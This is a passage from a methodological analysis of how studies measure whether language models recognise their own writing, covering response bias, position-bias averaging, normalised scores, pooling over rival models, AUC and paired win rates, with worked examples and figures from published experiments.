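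Reluctance to say yes may be common outside authorship too. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) studies when models decide to act, for instance by using a tool. Of the 21 models whose criterion it could determine well, 18 said yes less often than the rule in the question warranted. Some of this may reflect a preference for the word "No", so the study also used reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means go ahead. In four of the 16 models given reversed questions, a preference for one answer word explained most of the apparent caution. The other twelve were still cautious after accounting for that preference.

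*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models on nine tasks in English, German and Polish, and found that turning a question into a yes/no question significantly changed the answers. An authorship test that uses only "Did you write this?" therefore measures the effect of the yes/no format along with any effect of the text.

### Shifted scores, squeezed scores and written fifties

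Response bias shifts all the log-odds up or down by about the same amount, while underconfidence shrinks them all towards zero. The two are easy to confuse, but the case of an evaluator with very clean evidence shows how their effects differ.

| Evaluator | Confidence in own texts | Confidence in other texts | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (log-odds +2 and −2) | 0.88 | 0.12 | Right on both |
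| Shifted down by 4 | 0.12 | 0.002 | "No" to both |
| Squeezed to a twentieth | 0.525 | 0.475 | Right on both |

Shifting makes the yes/no answers unreliable and usually moves the raw confidences away from 0.5, but it brings balanced accuracy close to 0.5, so a paper that reports balanced accuracy will show a figure near 0.5. Squeezing clusters the raw confidences around 0.5 but leaves every answer correct, provided the software takes the more probable one. If the software samples answers according to their probabilities, the squeezed evaluator is right only 52.5% of the time. So if the raw confidences cluster at 0.5, response bias alone is an unlikely explanation, and underconfidence is a better candidate.

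Both changes keep the texts in the same order, so neither affects how often one of the evaluator's own texts scores higher than a text from another source. Unlike a modest score that reflects weak evidence, a squeezed score is also poorly calibrated. For example, all of the texts that score 0.525 in the table are the evaluator's own.

The open models in Laubrock's study show how much the scale can vary. In the base versions, the log-odds for texts of the same kind had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53, so a text one standard deviation above an even score would get a confidence of 0.55 to 0.63. After post-training, the standard deviation was 0.61 to 2.89, which corresponds to confidences of 0.65 to 0.95. The more extreme scores did not separate AI from human texts better. On textbook summaries, the base version of Gemma 3 12B had a $d'$ of 1.64, while the post-trained version had 0.68 on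 the same prompt.

A 50% that the model writes out may be different again, because people often use "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. Surveys that ask for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, get surprisingly many answers of exactly 50%. Fischhoff et al. (1999) found that this excess disappeared when respondents chose from a scale with explicit options instead of filling in a number. The problem was common enough that *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) explored how to redistribute the excess 50s among other values.

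Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the habit, though the survey results cannot show that they have. If a model writes "50%" for every text, its answers don't rank the texts, and no later adjustment of those numbers can recover a ranking, even if its token probabilities still differ between texts. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, used a check that would be easy to adapt. They asked 1,020 people for the probability of living or dying in the next ten years, and also whether the answer was a good estimate or the person did not know the chances. Another option is a scale with no exact middle, like the ten verbal classes mentioned earlier, in which "Less than even" is next to "Better than even" and the model has to choose a side.

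### Bias without a signal

A biased answer can hide a signal, but it isn't evidence of one. Llama 2, for example, gives about 0.73 to both its own summaries and human ones, so it has a clear bias towards yes and no visible ability to tell them apart. Lowering all four of its average confidences by 0.97 in log-odds, to remove the bias, brings the average for its own texts to 0.50 and the other three to between 0.49 and 0.51. A model with no evidence should produce scores like these. The reluctance of the models in Bai and colleagues' study doesn't show that they recognise their own texts either. Only a difference between their yes rates for their own and other texts could suggest that.

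Bias also cannot explain scores in the wrong order. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B had a $d'$ of −0.81 on Laubrock's chat messages, which means it tended to score the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. Bias shifts every score by the same amount, so it cannot change their order. The model must have been responding to a real difference between the texts but associating it with the wrong author.

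Even a positive $d'$ from one pair of rates needs some caution, because the formula assumes that the evidence varies equally in both groups. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) applied signal detection to three models' answers to factual questions and found unequal variation in all 42 conditions. The evidence for wrong answers was about 0.5 to 0.9 times as spread out as the evidence for right ones. Suppose the evidence of authorship had the same average for both groups, but was 0.6 times as spread out for other texts as for the evaluator's own. With the threshold at that average, the evaluator would say yes to half of each group and have a $d'$ of zero. With the threshold two of the other texts' standard deviations higher, it would say yes to 11.5% of its own texts and 2.3% of the others, and the formula would give a $d'$ of 0.80.

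Cacioli's results show that this can affect real comparisons. Mistral scored higher than Llama 3 on a fitted measure that allows for unequal spread (1.97 to 1.39), but lower on AUC (0.713 to 0.773). A single hit rate and false-alarm rate are therefore weak evidence of a hidden signal when a model very rarely answers yes. The confidences for individual texts are much more informative.

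## The case that averaging produced the 0.5

Researchers usually combine several confidences before they report a self-recognition score. They average over the two orders of a pair, divide one confidence by a sum, or pool the results from many generators. There are good reasons for each step, but any of them can produce a score near 0.5 even when the model's individual answers were far from 0.5 and depended on who wrote the text.

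### Averaging over the two orders

Suppose an evaluator gives "1" a probability of 0.98 whatever the two texts are. Its confidence in its own text is 0.98 when that text comes first and 0.02 after the swap, so the average for every pair in the test is (0.98 + 0.02)/2 = 0.5. An evaluator that compared the texts carefully and found neither more likely to be its own would get the same average.

Suppose this evaluator has some real ability, so that its own text has an advantage of $\Delta = 1$ in log-odds. Without position bias, its confidence would be 0.731. With a position bias of $b$, the log-odds are $\Delta + b$ when its own text comes first and $\Delta - b$ when it comes second. A probability of 0.98 corresponds to $b = 3.89$, which gives confidences of 0.993 and 0.053 and an average of only 0.523. Most of the advantage disappears because changes in log-odds have little effect on probabilities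 near 0 and 1. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a confidence of 0.98 by about one percentage point and a confidence of 0.02 by about three.

Averaging the log-odds instead gives (4.89 − 2.89)/2 = 1, which converts back to 0.731. The bias enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove this for models that judge pairs of answers, and they also derive how much the ordinary average shrinks the result:

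$$\bar{c} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \left(\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{1 - t^2}{1 - u^2t^2}, \qquad u = \tanh(\Delta/2),\quad t = \tanh(b/2)$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average confidence and $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. The fraction on the right is 1 when there is no position bias and approaches 0 as the bias grows. In the example it is about 0.098, so the average keeps a tenth of the true distance from 0.5. Even a large advantage nearly vanishes if the bias is extreme enough:

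| Probability of "1" when neither text has an advantage | Average, advantage of 1 | Average, advantage of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| 0.80 | 0.660 | 0.911 |
| 0.90 | 0.596 | 0.843 |
| 0.98 | 0.523 | 0.645 |
| 0.999 | 0.501 | 0.510 |

The same proof shows that, as long as the bias is finite, the average for a pair stays on the same side of 0.5 as the true preference and equals 0.5 only if there is no preference. An exact 0.5 would therefore show that the model has no preference, but papers print only three decimals, and an advantage of 1 rounds to 0.500 once the model gives its favourite position a probability of about 0.9996.

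Studies that count answers lose more information. If the software records the more probable digit, the evaluator in the example answers "1" in both orders, so it is right once and wrong once. Its accuracy on that pair is exactly 0.5, and no one can recover the advantage from the recorded answers.

The ordinary average is still a common choice. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) gives the formula and describes it as eliminating position bias. Averaging does this in the sense that the two texts' scores always add up to 1, so neither text benefits from its position, but it doesn't undo the shrinkage. The same paper also tries treating the bias as a shift, estimated from the model's average preference for the first position over many pairs. This needs only one order per pair, which halves the number of model calls.

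Position bias remains large in some recent models, at least when they judge quality. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates the bias on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, as −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A negative number means a preference for the second text. If these figures are log-odds, as in Cai and colleagues' model, a text with an advantage of 1 would score about 0.73, 0.72 and 0.59 respectively, averaged over both orders. The paper classes 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons as biased. The model chose the second text in both orders in 794 of them, and the first text in both orders in one.

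### The controls from 2024

Panickssery and colleagues demonstrated the problem while trying to rule out side effects of training. They trained extra versions of GPT-3.5 on tasks unrelated to authorship. One version learned to always answer "1" and another learned to answer at random. Both scored 0.5 in the pairwise test on XSUM and on CNN/DailyMail, regardless of which of the two datasets they were trained on.

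Both versions also switched to the other summary on every pair when the order changed. This is expected of a model that always answers "1" but odd for a random one, since two independent coin flips would pick the same summary about half the time. Presumably the training gave "1" and "2" nearly equal probabilities, with a slight lean towards the same digit each time, and that lean decided which answer counted as the model's choice. A model that is almost certain of "1" and one that gives both digits nearly equal probability can therefore have the same score and reversal rate, but their confidence in each order would differ.

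The same is true of untrained Llama 2, which reversed its choice on every CNN/DailyMail pair and scored 0.505. Assume for simplicity that every pair had the same bias and the same advantage. The published average is then compatible with three different scores without the bias: roughly 0.505 if Llama 2 gave its favourite position a probability of 0.60, 0.56 if that probability was 0.98, and 0.91 if it was 0.999.

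On XSUM, Llama 2 reversed on 83% of pairs. GPT-3.5 reversed on 58% of XSUM pairs and 62% of CNN/DailyMail pairs, and GPT-4 on 31% and 38%. The evaluators that reversed most often tended to have scores nearest 0.5. Shrinkage would produce this pattern, but so would inability, because an evaluator that can't tell which text is its own has only position to base its answer on.

Training GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries also reduced its position bias. After training on 500 XSUM articles, it reversed its choice on only 10% of XSUM pairs when the order was swapped, and its score rose from 0.535 to 0.896. Some of that rise could come from the weaker bias no longer hiding an ability the model already had. That can't explain all of it, because the choices it made consistently in both orders also became more accurate.

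(Llama 2's trained controls are less useful. The versions trained to answer at random scored between 0.543 and 0.673, and one version trained always to answer "1" has a score of 0.949 on CNN/DailyMail despite reversing on 97.6% of pairs. When a model reverses, its own text gets more than 0.5 in one order and less than 0.5 in the other, so the average for that pair must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. A score of 0.949 is impossible under the stated rule, and there must be an error in one of the figures.)

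### Dividing by the sum of two confidences

The individual test doesn't average over orders, but the division in the normalised score can also pull its results towards 0.5. In the table below, the model's own text always has an advantage of 1 in log-odds.

| Confidence on other text | Confidence on own text | Normalised score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.728 | 0.990 |
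| 0.10 | 0.232 | 0.699 | 0.909 |
| 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.594 | 0.667 |
| 0.90 | 0.961 | 0.516 | 0.526 |

The last column follows because no confidence can exceed 1. If the other text gets $p$, the normalised score is at most $1/(1+p)$. An evaluator that gives 0.90 to other models' texts would score only 0.526 even if it recognised its own with complete certainty.

Some algebra shows where the compression comes from. The normalised score is

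$$\frac{c_{\text{own}}}{c_{\text{own}} + c_{\text{other}}} = \sigma(\ln c_{\text{own}} - \ln c_{\text{other}})$$

so it depends on the gap between the logarithms of the two confidences rather than the gap between their log-odds. For confidences near 0 the two gaps are almost the same. Near 1 they are very different, because $\ln c$ flattens out at zero while the log-odds keep growing. The normalised score is therefore a fair summary for an evaluator that nearly always says no, and a poor one for an evaluator that usually says yes.

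For this reason, normalised scores are not comparable between a model biased towards yes and one biased towards no. GPT-3.5 leaned towards yes and GPT-4 towards no. Applying the formula to each model's average raw confidence on its own summaries and on human summaries gives about 0.53 for GPT-3.5 and 0.75 for GPT-4. Using the gaps in log-odds instead gives 0.68 and 0.76. This calculation is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that most of the apparent difference between the two models in this comparison comes from the division in the formula.

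The rule can also give an evaluator that ignores the text almost the same score as one that reads it but learns nothing from it. The Llama 2 versions trained to always answer "1" had normalised scores of exactly 0.500 against every other source on both collections, and untrained Llama 2's scores were almost the same.

### Pooling over generators

A score may also be an average over several rival authors, in which case 0.5 can result from combining scores above and below 0.5. If an evaluator is right 70% of the time against one rival and 30% of the time against another, with equal numbers of pairs, its average accuracy is 50%.

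Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, report a case very close to this. They had models solve short Python problems from MBPP, a standard coding benchmark, and asked each evaluator which of two solutions it had written. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, 39.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31.5% against GPT-5. The mean of the three is 51.6%. Each result differs clearly from chance, and position bias cannot have produced them, because weighting both positions equally changed no result by more than 1.5 points.

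The largest body of evidence on why accuracy varies so much from rival to rival comes from St. Amand and colleagues. Their 21 models came from seven providers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the models ran both with and without written-out reasoning, which made 24 evaluators. Each model answered 250 prompts in four task domains:

- 50 WikiHow articles to summarise, from WikiSum
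- 100 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots
- 50 questions on sensitive subjects, from PKU-SafeRLHF
- 50 programming tasks, from BigCodeBench

The study used six set-ups, each run on all four domains. Four of them combined the pairwise and individual tests with two ways of showing the candidate text, either in the user's message or in the conversation as though the evaluator had just written it. The other two asked about quality instead of authorship in nearly the same words, with the text only in the user's message. The smallest comparisons covered only 13 models.

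Accuracy varied widely. In the pairwise test with the text in the user's message, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.80 or higher in every domain, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 0.95 on the WikiHow summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite fell significantly below 0.5 in several domains.

Evaluators were nearly always right against much weaker generators and fell below chance against stronger ones. For a given evaluator and domain, the gap in Arena ratings explained 23% to 34% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the set-up. The obvious explanation is that evaluators tend to claim whichever text seems best, as Davidson and colleagues found. The effects of this tendency can cancel out when results are averaged over weak and strong rivals.

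For example, the study's fitted line puts GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy in the pairwise test at 0.519 against a generator with the same rating. The slope given earlier adds about 0.15 for every 100 points that it is rated above the generator. It should therefore score about 0.67 against a generator rated 100 points lower and 0.37 against one rated 100 points higher. With equal numbers of both, the pooled score would be 0.52, which would hide the fact that its answers depended on the texts.

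### Judged quality and recognition of authorship

If evaluators only picked the better text, they should score about 0.5 against generators of equal quality. St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy at equal Arena rating by fitting lines with one common slope and a separate height for each evaluator and domain. In the pairwise test with the text in the user's message, 21 of 23 evaluators had estimates above 0.5, and 17 had 95% intervals wholly above it. The 24th evaluator, Qwen 2.5 7B, was excluded because it has no Arena rating. The average was 0.599, and the highest was 0.784 for Qwen 3.0 80B. In the corresponding individual test, 19 of 23 were above 0.5, all with intervals wholly above it, but the average was only 0.540.

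This is decent evidence that accuracy depends on more than judged quality, though it is weaker than the counts suggest. The intervals are too narrow, as the study acknowledges, because the calculation treats evaluators' results as independent even though many of them were tested against the same generators. Some of the estimates are also extrapolations. The fit gives Llama 3.1 8B an accuracy of 0.643 against an equally rated model, but every other rated model in the study was at least 82 points above it, so that figure relies on the slope estimated from other evaluators.

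As a more direct check, the researchers kept only pairs of models within 20 rating points of each other. In the full data, higher-rated evaluators were more accurate in the pairwise test, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.80 across the four domains. Among the closely matched pairs, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. So much of the strong models' lead seems to come from being paired with weak opponents. Some evaluators still beat chance on the matched pairs, but few pairs remained, and a larger share of them came from the same developer.

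An Arena rating is also a rough measure of quality. It reflects people's votes on all sorts of requests, whereas an evaluator that claims the better text as its own judges the two texts in front of it by its own standards. Two models with equal ratings may each prefer their own style. Each would then pick its own text more than half the time, even if it judged only quality. Accuracy above 0.5 at equal ratings could therefore come from recognition or from this preference.

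The answers to the quality question fit either explanation. In the pairwise test, evaluators that often identified their own text correctly also tended to rate it as better, with an $R^2$ of 0.61 to 0.89 depending on the domain. But each judgement may influence the other. When St. Amand and colleagues trained three smaller models to claim their own text, the models preferred it more often in pairwise comparisons, by a median of 25 percentage points. The researchers then trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B, and when it acted as a judge, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher than before.

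Panickssery and colleagues found something similar without training, by showing evaluators an author label for each summary. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones. On CNN/DailyMail it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and the labels didn't affect Llama 2's preference on either dataset. So a belief about authorship at least sometimes shapes the judgement of quality, and a high correlation between the two can't establish which came first.

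One way to separate them is to remove the evaluator's own text from the comparison. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) did this for self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions that an evaluator had answered wrongly or less well than another model, and measured the probability that the evaluator voted for its own inferior answer. They then replaced that answer with an equally inferior one from a third model and measured again. Most of the apparent self-preference remained. On average, they attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty about hard questions.

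For Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics problems, apparent self-preference fell from 30.6% to −5.1% after subtracting the votes for the replacement. For Qwen 2.5 72B, it fell from 54.1% to 20.0%, so some judges did prefer their own answers. These results make a general preference for one's own text a less convincing explanation of accuracy above 0.5 when ratings are equal. However, they come from a different question and mostly from older models, so the proportions may not carry over. The same design could easily be used to test self-recognition. If an evaluator claims another writer's text as often as its own when the two are equally good, it is responding to quality.

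Length is a simpler cue, and St. Amand and colleagues did not control for it. In the coding study, Barkhordar and Thapa compared 14 combinations of evaluator and rival. Accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the evaluator's own solution was the longer one. In 12 of the 14 combinations, evaluators picked the longer solution on 59% to 87% of items. GPT-5 seems to have relied more on documentation. In its comparison with Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5 chose the solution with a docstring (a short description inside the code) in 85.4% of the 199 pairs where only one solution had one.

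An evaluator may take longer and better documented code for better code, so its use of these cues does not rule out that it was judging quality. But the cues do show that an evaluator can score far above or below chance with little knowledge of its own style. Barkhordar and Thapa removed docstrings, comments and type hints and replaced local names with neutral ones, without changing how the programs worked. When they retested twelve results, ten fell between 44% and 58%, none of them significantly different from chance. The other two followed a remaining difference in length. A separate program trained to identify the code's authors could still do so for most pairs of the stripped code, so the code still contained cues other than those the evaluators had been using.

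### Testing the explanation on the published scores

Order averaging and division by a sum act on each pair separately, so they can produce a tight cluster of individual scores around 0.5. Pooling cannot produce such a cluster, because it brings only the overall mean to 0.5, and the individual scores may be anywhere between 0 and 1. A plot of the individual scores, or a separate mean for each generator, would usually show whether pooling produced the 0.5. None of these operations can explain a tight cluster of raw confidences on single texts, because those have not been averaged or divided.

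Averaging can hide a signal, but that possibility is not evidence that there was one. An evaluator that always answers "1" regardless of the texts scores 0.5, and averaging its log-odds also gives 0.5. When position bias is strong, the score corrected by averaging log-odds is also very sensitive to slight changes in very small probabilities. If the confidence in the less favoured order rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the average log-odds rise by 0.35, which can raise a corrected score from 0.50 to 0.59. A single corrected pair is therefore weak evidence, and a real signal has to appear consistently over many pairs.

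Division probably doesn't explain Llama 2's normalised scores on news summaries, because its average raw confidence was already about the same for its own summaries and human ones. Without its confidence in each order of the summaries, we can't tell whether averaging produced its pairwise score of 0.505.

Position bias alone cannot explain GPT-3.5's pairwise score of 0.481 on CNN/DailyMail. Under Cai and colleagues' model, averaging moves a preference towards 0.5 but never past it, so GPT-3.5 must have favoured the other summary in at least some pairs. This means it was responding to something in the texts and attributing it to the wrong author.

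## Whether own texts score higher than others

To find out whether an evaluator responds to authorship, researchers have to compare its scores for its own texts with its scores for texts by others, rather than compare either set of scores with 0.5.

The three explanations for a score near 0.5 imply different results when the evaluator's own texts are compared with others. If the evaluator cannot distinguish them, its own texts should score higher about as often as they score lower. If it can, but bias or underconfidence hides this in its answers, its own texts should tend to score higher even when every answer is "no". If averaging or division produced the 0.5, any difference should appear in the confidences before that step.

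### Counting pairs

AUC is the probability that a random own text gets a higher confidence score than a random other text, with ties counted as half. Suppose an evaluator gives three of its own texts 0.53, 0.51 and 0.49, and three texts it didn't write 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48. The six scores average 0.50. Comparing each own text with each other text gives nine pairs. A pair counts as one point if the own text has the higher score and half a point if the scores are equal.

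| Own text | Against 0.50 | Against 0.49 | Against 0.48 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.49 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ |

The own texts win 7½ points out of 9, so the AUC is 0.83. In general,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{own texts} \times \text{other texts}}$$

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and applying the same strictly increasing function to all of them doesn't change that order. Multiplying all six log-odds by 20 turns the own scores into 0.92, 0.69 and 0.31 and the others into 0.50, 0.31 and 0.17. Subtracting 4 from the original log-odds instead puts all six scores between 0.016 and 0.021, so the evaluator would answer "no" every time. The AUC is still 0.83 in both cases. Underconfidence and response bias therefore don't change the AUC, provided they affect all the texts in the same way.

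Rounding can hide a difference between the scores of own texts and others, because it turns different scores into equal ones. The six confidences between 0.016 and 0.021 all round to 0.02 at two decimal places. Every pair is then tied, so the AUC is 0.5. AUC should therefore be calculated from unrounded token probabilities.

AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't show how often an evaluator will claim a text as its own. Cacioli points out that two models with the same AUC can have very different criteria and would then need different remedies.

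### AUC and d′

AUC has a simple relationship to $d'$, the distance between the average evidence for own and other texts in standard deviations. Suppose both kinds of evidence follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the evidence for a random other text from the evidence for a random own text gives a difference that averages $d'$. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, because the variances of the two texts add up. The own text wins when the difference is above zero, so

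$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. A $d'$ of 0 gives an AUC of 0.50, a $d'$ of 1 gives 0.76, and a $d'$ of 2 gives 0.92.

Laubrock uses the formula in reverse, calculating $d'$ from the AUC of the models' log-odds. This avoids a weakness in calculating it from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish word pairs they had generated from pairs they had received. In one experiment the hit rate was almost at its maximum, so differences in $d'$ came only from the false-alarm rate. A model that rarely claimed a pair it had received got a high $d'$, which could have reflected either good discrimination or a bias against claiming pairs.

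AUC can still be read as a share of pairs when the evidence isn't normally distributed or the spreads differ, although the formula no longer holds. But it may not reflect a difference in spread. If the scores of own and other texts are normally distributed with the same average, the AUC is 0.5 even if the own texts' scores vary twice as much. A plot of both groups' scores would show the difference.

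### Four evaluators that average 0.5

The four invented evaluators below each judge a large set of texts, half of which they wrote. The calibration error in the table is the average of two gaps, one for texts scored above 0.5 and one for texts scored below. Each gap is the difference between the group's average confidence and the share of its texts that the evaluator wrote.

| Evaluator | Mean on own texts | Mean on other texts | Standard deviation of all scores | Own share of texts above 0.5 | Calibration error | AUC |
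|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Uninformed | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.004 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| (b) Faint signal | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.004 | 84% | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| (c) Confident guesser | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (d) Reversed | 0.497 | 0.503 | 0.004 | 16% | 0.34 | 0.08 |

The uninformed evaluator gives both kinds of text the same range of scores, close to 0.5. This is what the "cannot tell" explanation predicts.

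The evaluator with a faint signal has nearly the same histogram when the two kinds of text are combined. But within each kind, its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.003, so the 0.006 gap between the averages gives a $d'$ of 2. This evaluator is right about 84% of the time if the software takes the more probable answer, but only 50.3% of the time if the software samples answers according to their probabilities. Rounding its confidences to two decimal places would lower its AUC from 0.92 to about 0.72. Recalibration could turn its tiny differences into useful confidences, because the scores are already mostly in the right order.

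The confident guesser answers 0 or 1 regardless of who wrote the text. AUC alone would not distinguish it from the uninformed evaluator, but the standard deviation of the scores does.

The reversed evaluator has the same overall mean, spread and calibration error as the evaluator with a faint signal. It gives its own texts lower scores than others' texts in 92% of pairs, so it separates the two groups equally well, but in the wrong direction.

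### Scores below chance

An AUC reliably below 0.5 is evidence that an evaluator can detect a difference between the two kinds of text, because an evaluator with no information would have an AUC near 0.5 on a large test. Reversing the evaluator's answers would turn an AUC of 0.08 into 0.92. However, an AUC far below 0.5 does not show that the model recognises its own style.

Laubrock found several such results when models judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings of the German chat messages had AUCs of 0.20 to 0.34, depending on the prompt. The $d'$ of −0.81 for the post-trained Gemma 3 12B corresponds to an AUC of about 0.28. Yes/no answers would often have hidden this kind of reversal, because in 23 of 36 conditions with the plain prompt, the open models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

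The chat messages also suggest that the order was reversed because the models relied on a stereotype of AI prose that did not fit short messages. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability as signs of AI writing, but the AI messages in this collection had a more verb-heavy style and a more varied vocabulary than the human ones.

Putting 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The base version of Gemma 3 4B went from a $d'$ of −0.21 to 0.48, or from an AUC of about 0.44 to 0.63. The post-trained version improved from −0.72 to −0.27 but remained below chance. This supports the view that the models failed partly because they associated the wrong features with AI, since the examples show which features go with AI text but don't make the texts any easier to distinguish.

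Researchers should not swap an evaluator's answers just because its AUC is below 0.5. Even an evaluator that is guessing will score slightly below 0.5 about half the time, and swapping only in those cases would make guessing look like weak discrimination. It is fairer to decide whether to swap using one set of texts and then measure the AUC on another. As with accuracy, researchers should report a separate AUC for each rival author.

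### Matching texts by source

AUC compares each of the model's own texts with every text the model did not write, including texts on unrelated topics. This can hide a signal if topic affects confidence more than authorship does. The paired win rate compares only texts written from the same source or for the same task, and measures how often the model's own text gets the higher confidence.

Suppose the choice of article shifts an evaluator's log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, authorship adds 0.1 to its own texts, and all other variation has a standard deviation of 0.1. With normal curves, the two measures are

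$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{2(1^2 + 0.1^2)}}\right) \approx 0.53, \qquad \text{win rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.1^2}}\right) \approx 0.76$$

Both calculations use the same evaluator and scores. The two texts in a pair share an article, so the article's effect cancels out in the win rate, even if some articles make authorship harder to judge by lowering every confidence.

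Matching also prevents differences in topic from looking like self-recognition. If an evaluator's own texts were mostly about sport and the others mostly about politics, a tendency to score sports writing higher would raise its AUC even if it could not recognise its own writing. Comparing two summaries of the same article avoids this problem, though differences in length or quality can still affect which summary scores higher.

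A normalised score exceeds 0.5 exactly when the model's own text has the higher confidence score of the pair, so the share of individual normalised scores above 0.5, before averaging, would give the paired win rate.

### Llama 3 8B on single texts

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, used the paired win rate to score an individual test. They tested the base and post-trained chat versions of a small open model from Meta. They gave each version one text at a time, along with the source and the writing instructions, and asked it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it had written the text. They then counted how often "Yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after the matching human one.

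The researchers trimmed the texts to the same length because length had been an easy clue in an earlier pairwise test. A model that couldn't recognise its own text would score it higher than the other text in about 50% of the pairs.

| Dataset | Type of text | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | News highlights | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM | One-sentence news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
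| DOLLY | Summaries of, and information from, Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| SAD | Continuations of texts such as Reddit posts and the EU AI Act | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model was reliably above 50% on every dataset except DOLLY. (The datasets had at least 1,000 texts each, but the paper's p-values fit about 400 pairs.) The results are modest, since even 65.8% corresponds to a $d'$ of only about 0.58 within pairs under the equal-variance normal model. But a count of yeses and noes could easily miss this tendency.

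The base model's results are consistent with it being unable to tell its own texts from others. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model learned its own style during post-training, which the base model did not go through. The base model's writing may also be closer to human writing, and so harder to tell apart from it. The researchers partly addressed this by having the base model judge the chat model's texts, which it could barely distinguish from human texts, if at all. The base model may also be worse at answering questions, since post-training teaches a model to follow instructions.

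When the chat model told its own texts from human ones, it may have recognised the general style of AI assistants rather than anything specific to itself. In the pairwise test, it could at first also tell its own texts from other AI models' on the three datasets that used summaries and similar tasks. After the researchers made the texts equal in length, this ability disappeared or became much weaker, except against the base model, whose output was sometimes garbled. The chat model could still tell its own texts from human ones.

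The base model also used length, but it treated longer summaries as someone else's, even though its own were longer than the human ones. Like the models that misjudged the German chat messages, it had found a real difference and misinterpreted it. On the two news collections, it did worse with the original texts than with the trimmed ones.

The prompt can also change whether a model's win rate is above or below chance. When the chat model judged the XSUM summaries without the articles or instructions, its win rate fell from 61.0% to 40.6%, significantly below chance. On the longer SAD texts, the win rate barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%. Ackerman and Panickssery think the model needed the context to override its first impression of the short summaries. Since a result below 50% can depend on the prompt, it need not reflect a fixed belief about the model's own style.

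### Choices that survive a change of order

In a pairwise test, the evaluator's choices can show that it distinguishes its own text from others, even if researchers recorded only "1" or "2". Researchers can first set aside every pair on which the evaluator chose a different text after the order changed. Position alone cannot explain why more of the remaining choices would be right than wrong. If the evaluator cannot tell which text is its own, each of these choices is equally likely to be right or wrong.

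The sign test compares the number of right choices with what a fair coin would give. Suppose ten choices are consistent and eight are right. A fair coin gives eight or more heads in ten tosses about 5.5% of the time, so this would be weak evidence that the model can tell its own text from others. Eighty right out of a hundred consistent choices would be very strong evidence, provided the pairs were independent.

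Panickssery and colleagues published the shares needed for this comparison. They used the same prompts for every collection. Each row combines pairs against different rival authors.

| Evaluator and collection | Published score | Reversed | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Right among consistent choices | Estimated win rate without position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.672 | 31.1% | 53.8% | 15.1% | 78% | 71% |
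| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.747 | 38.3% | 59.5% | 2.2% | 96% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.535 | 58.2% | 26.9% | 14.9% | 64% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.481 | 62.0% | 14.9% | 23.0% | 39% | 44% |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.514 | 83.2% | 8.7% | 8.1% | 52% | 51% |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.505 | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

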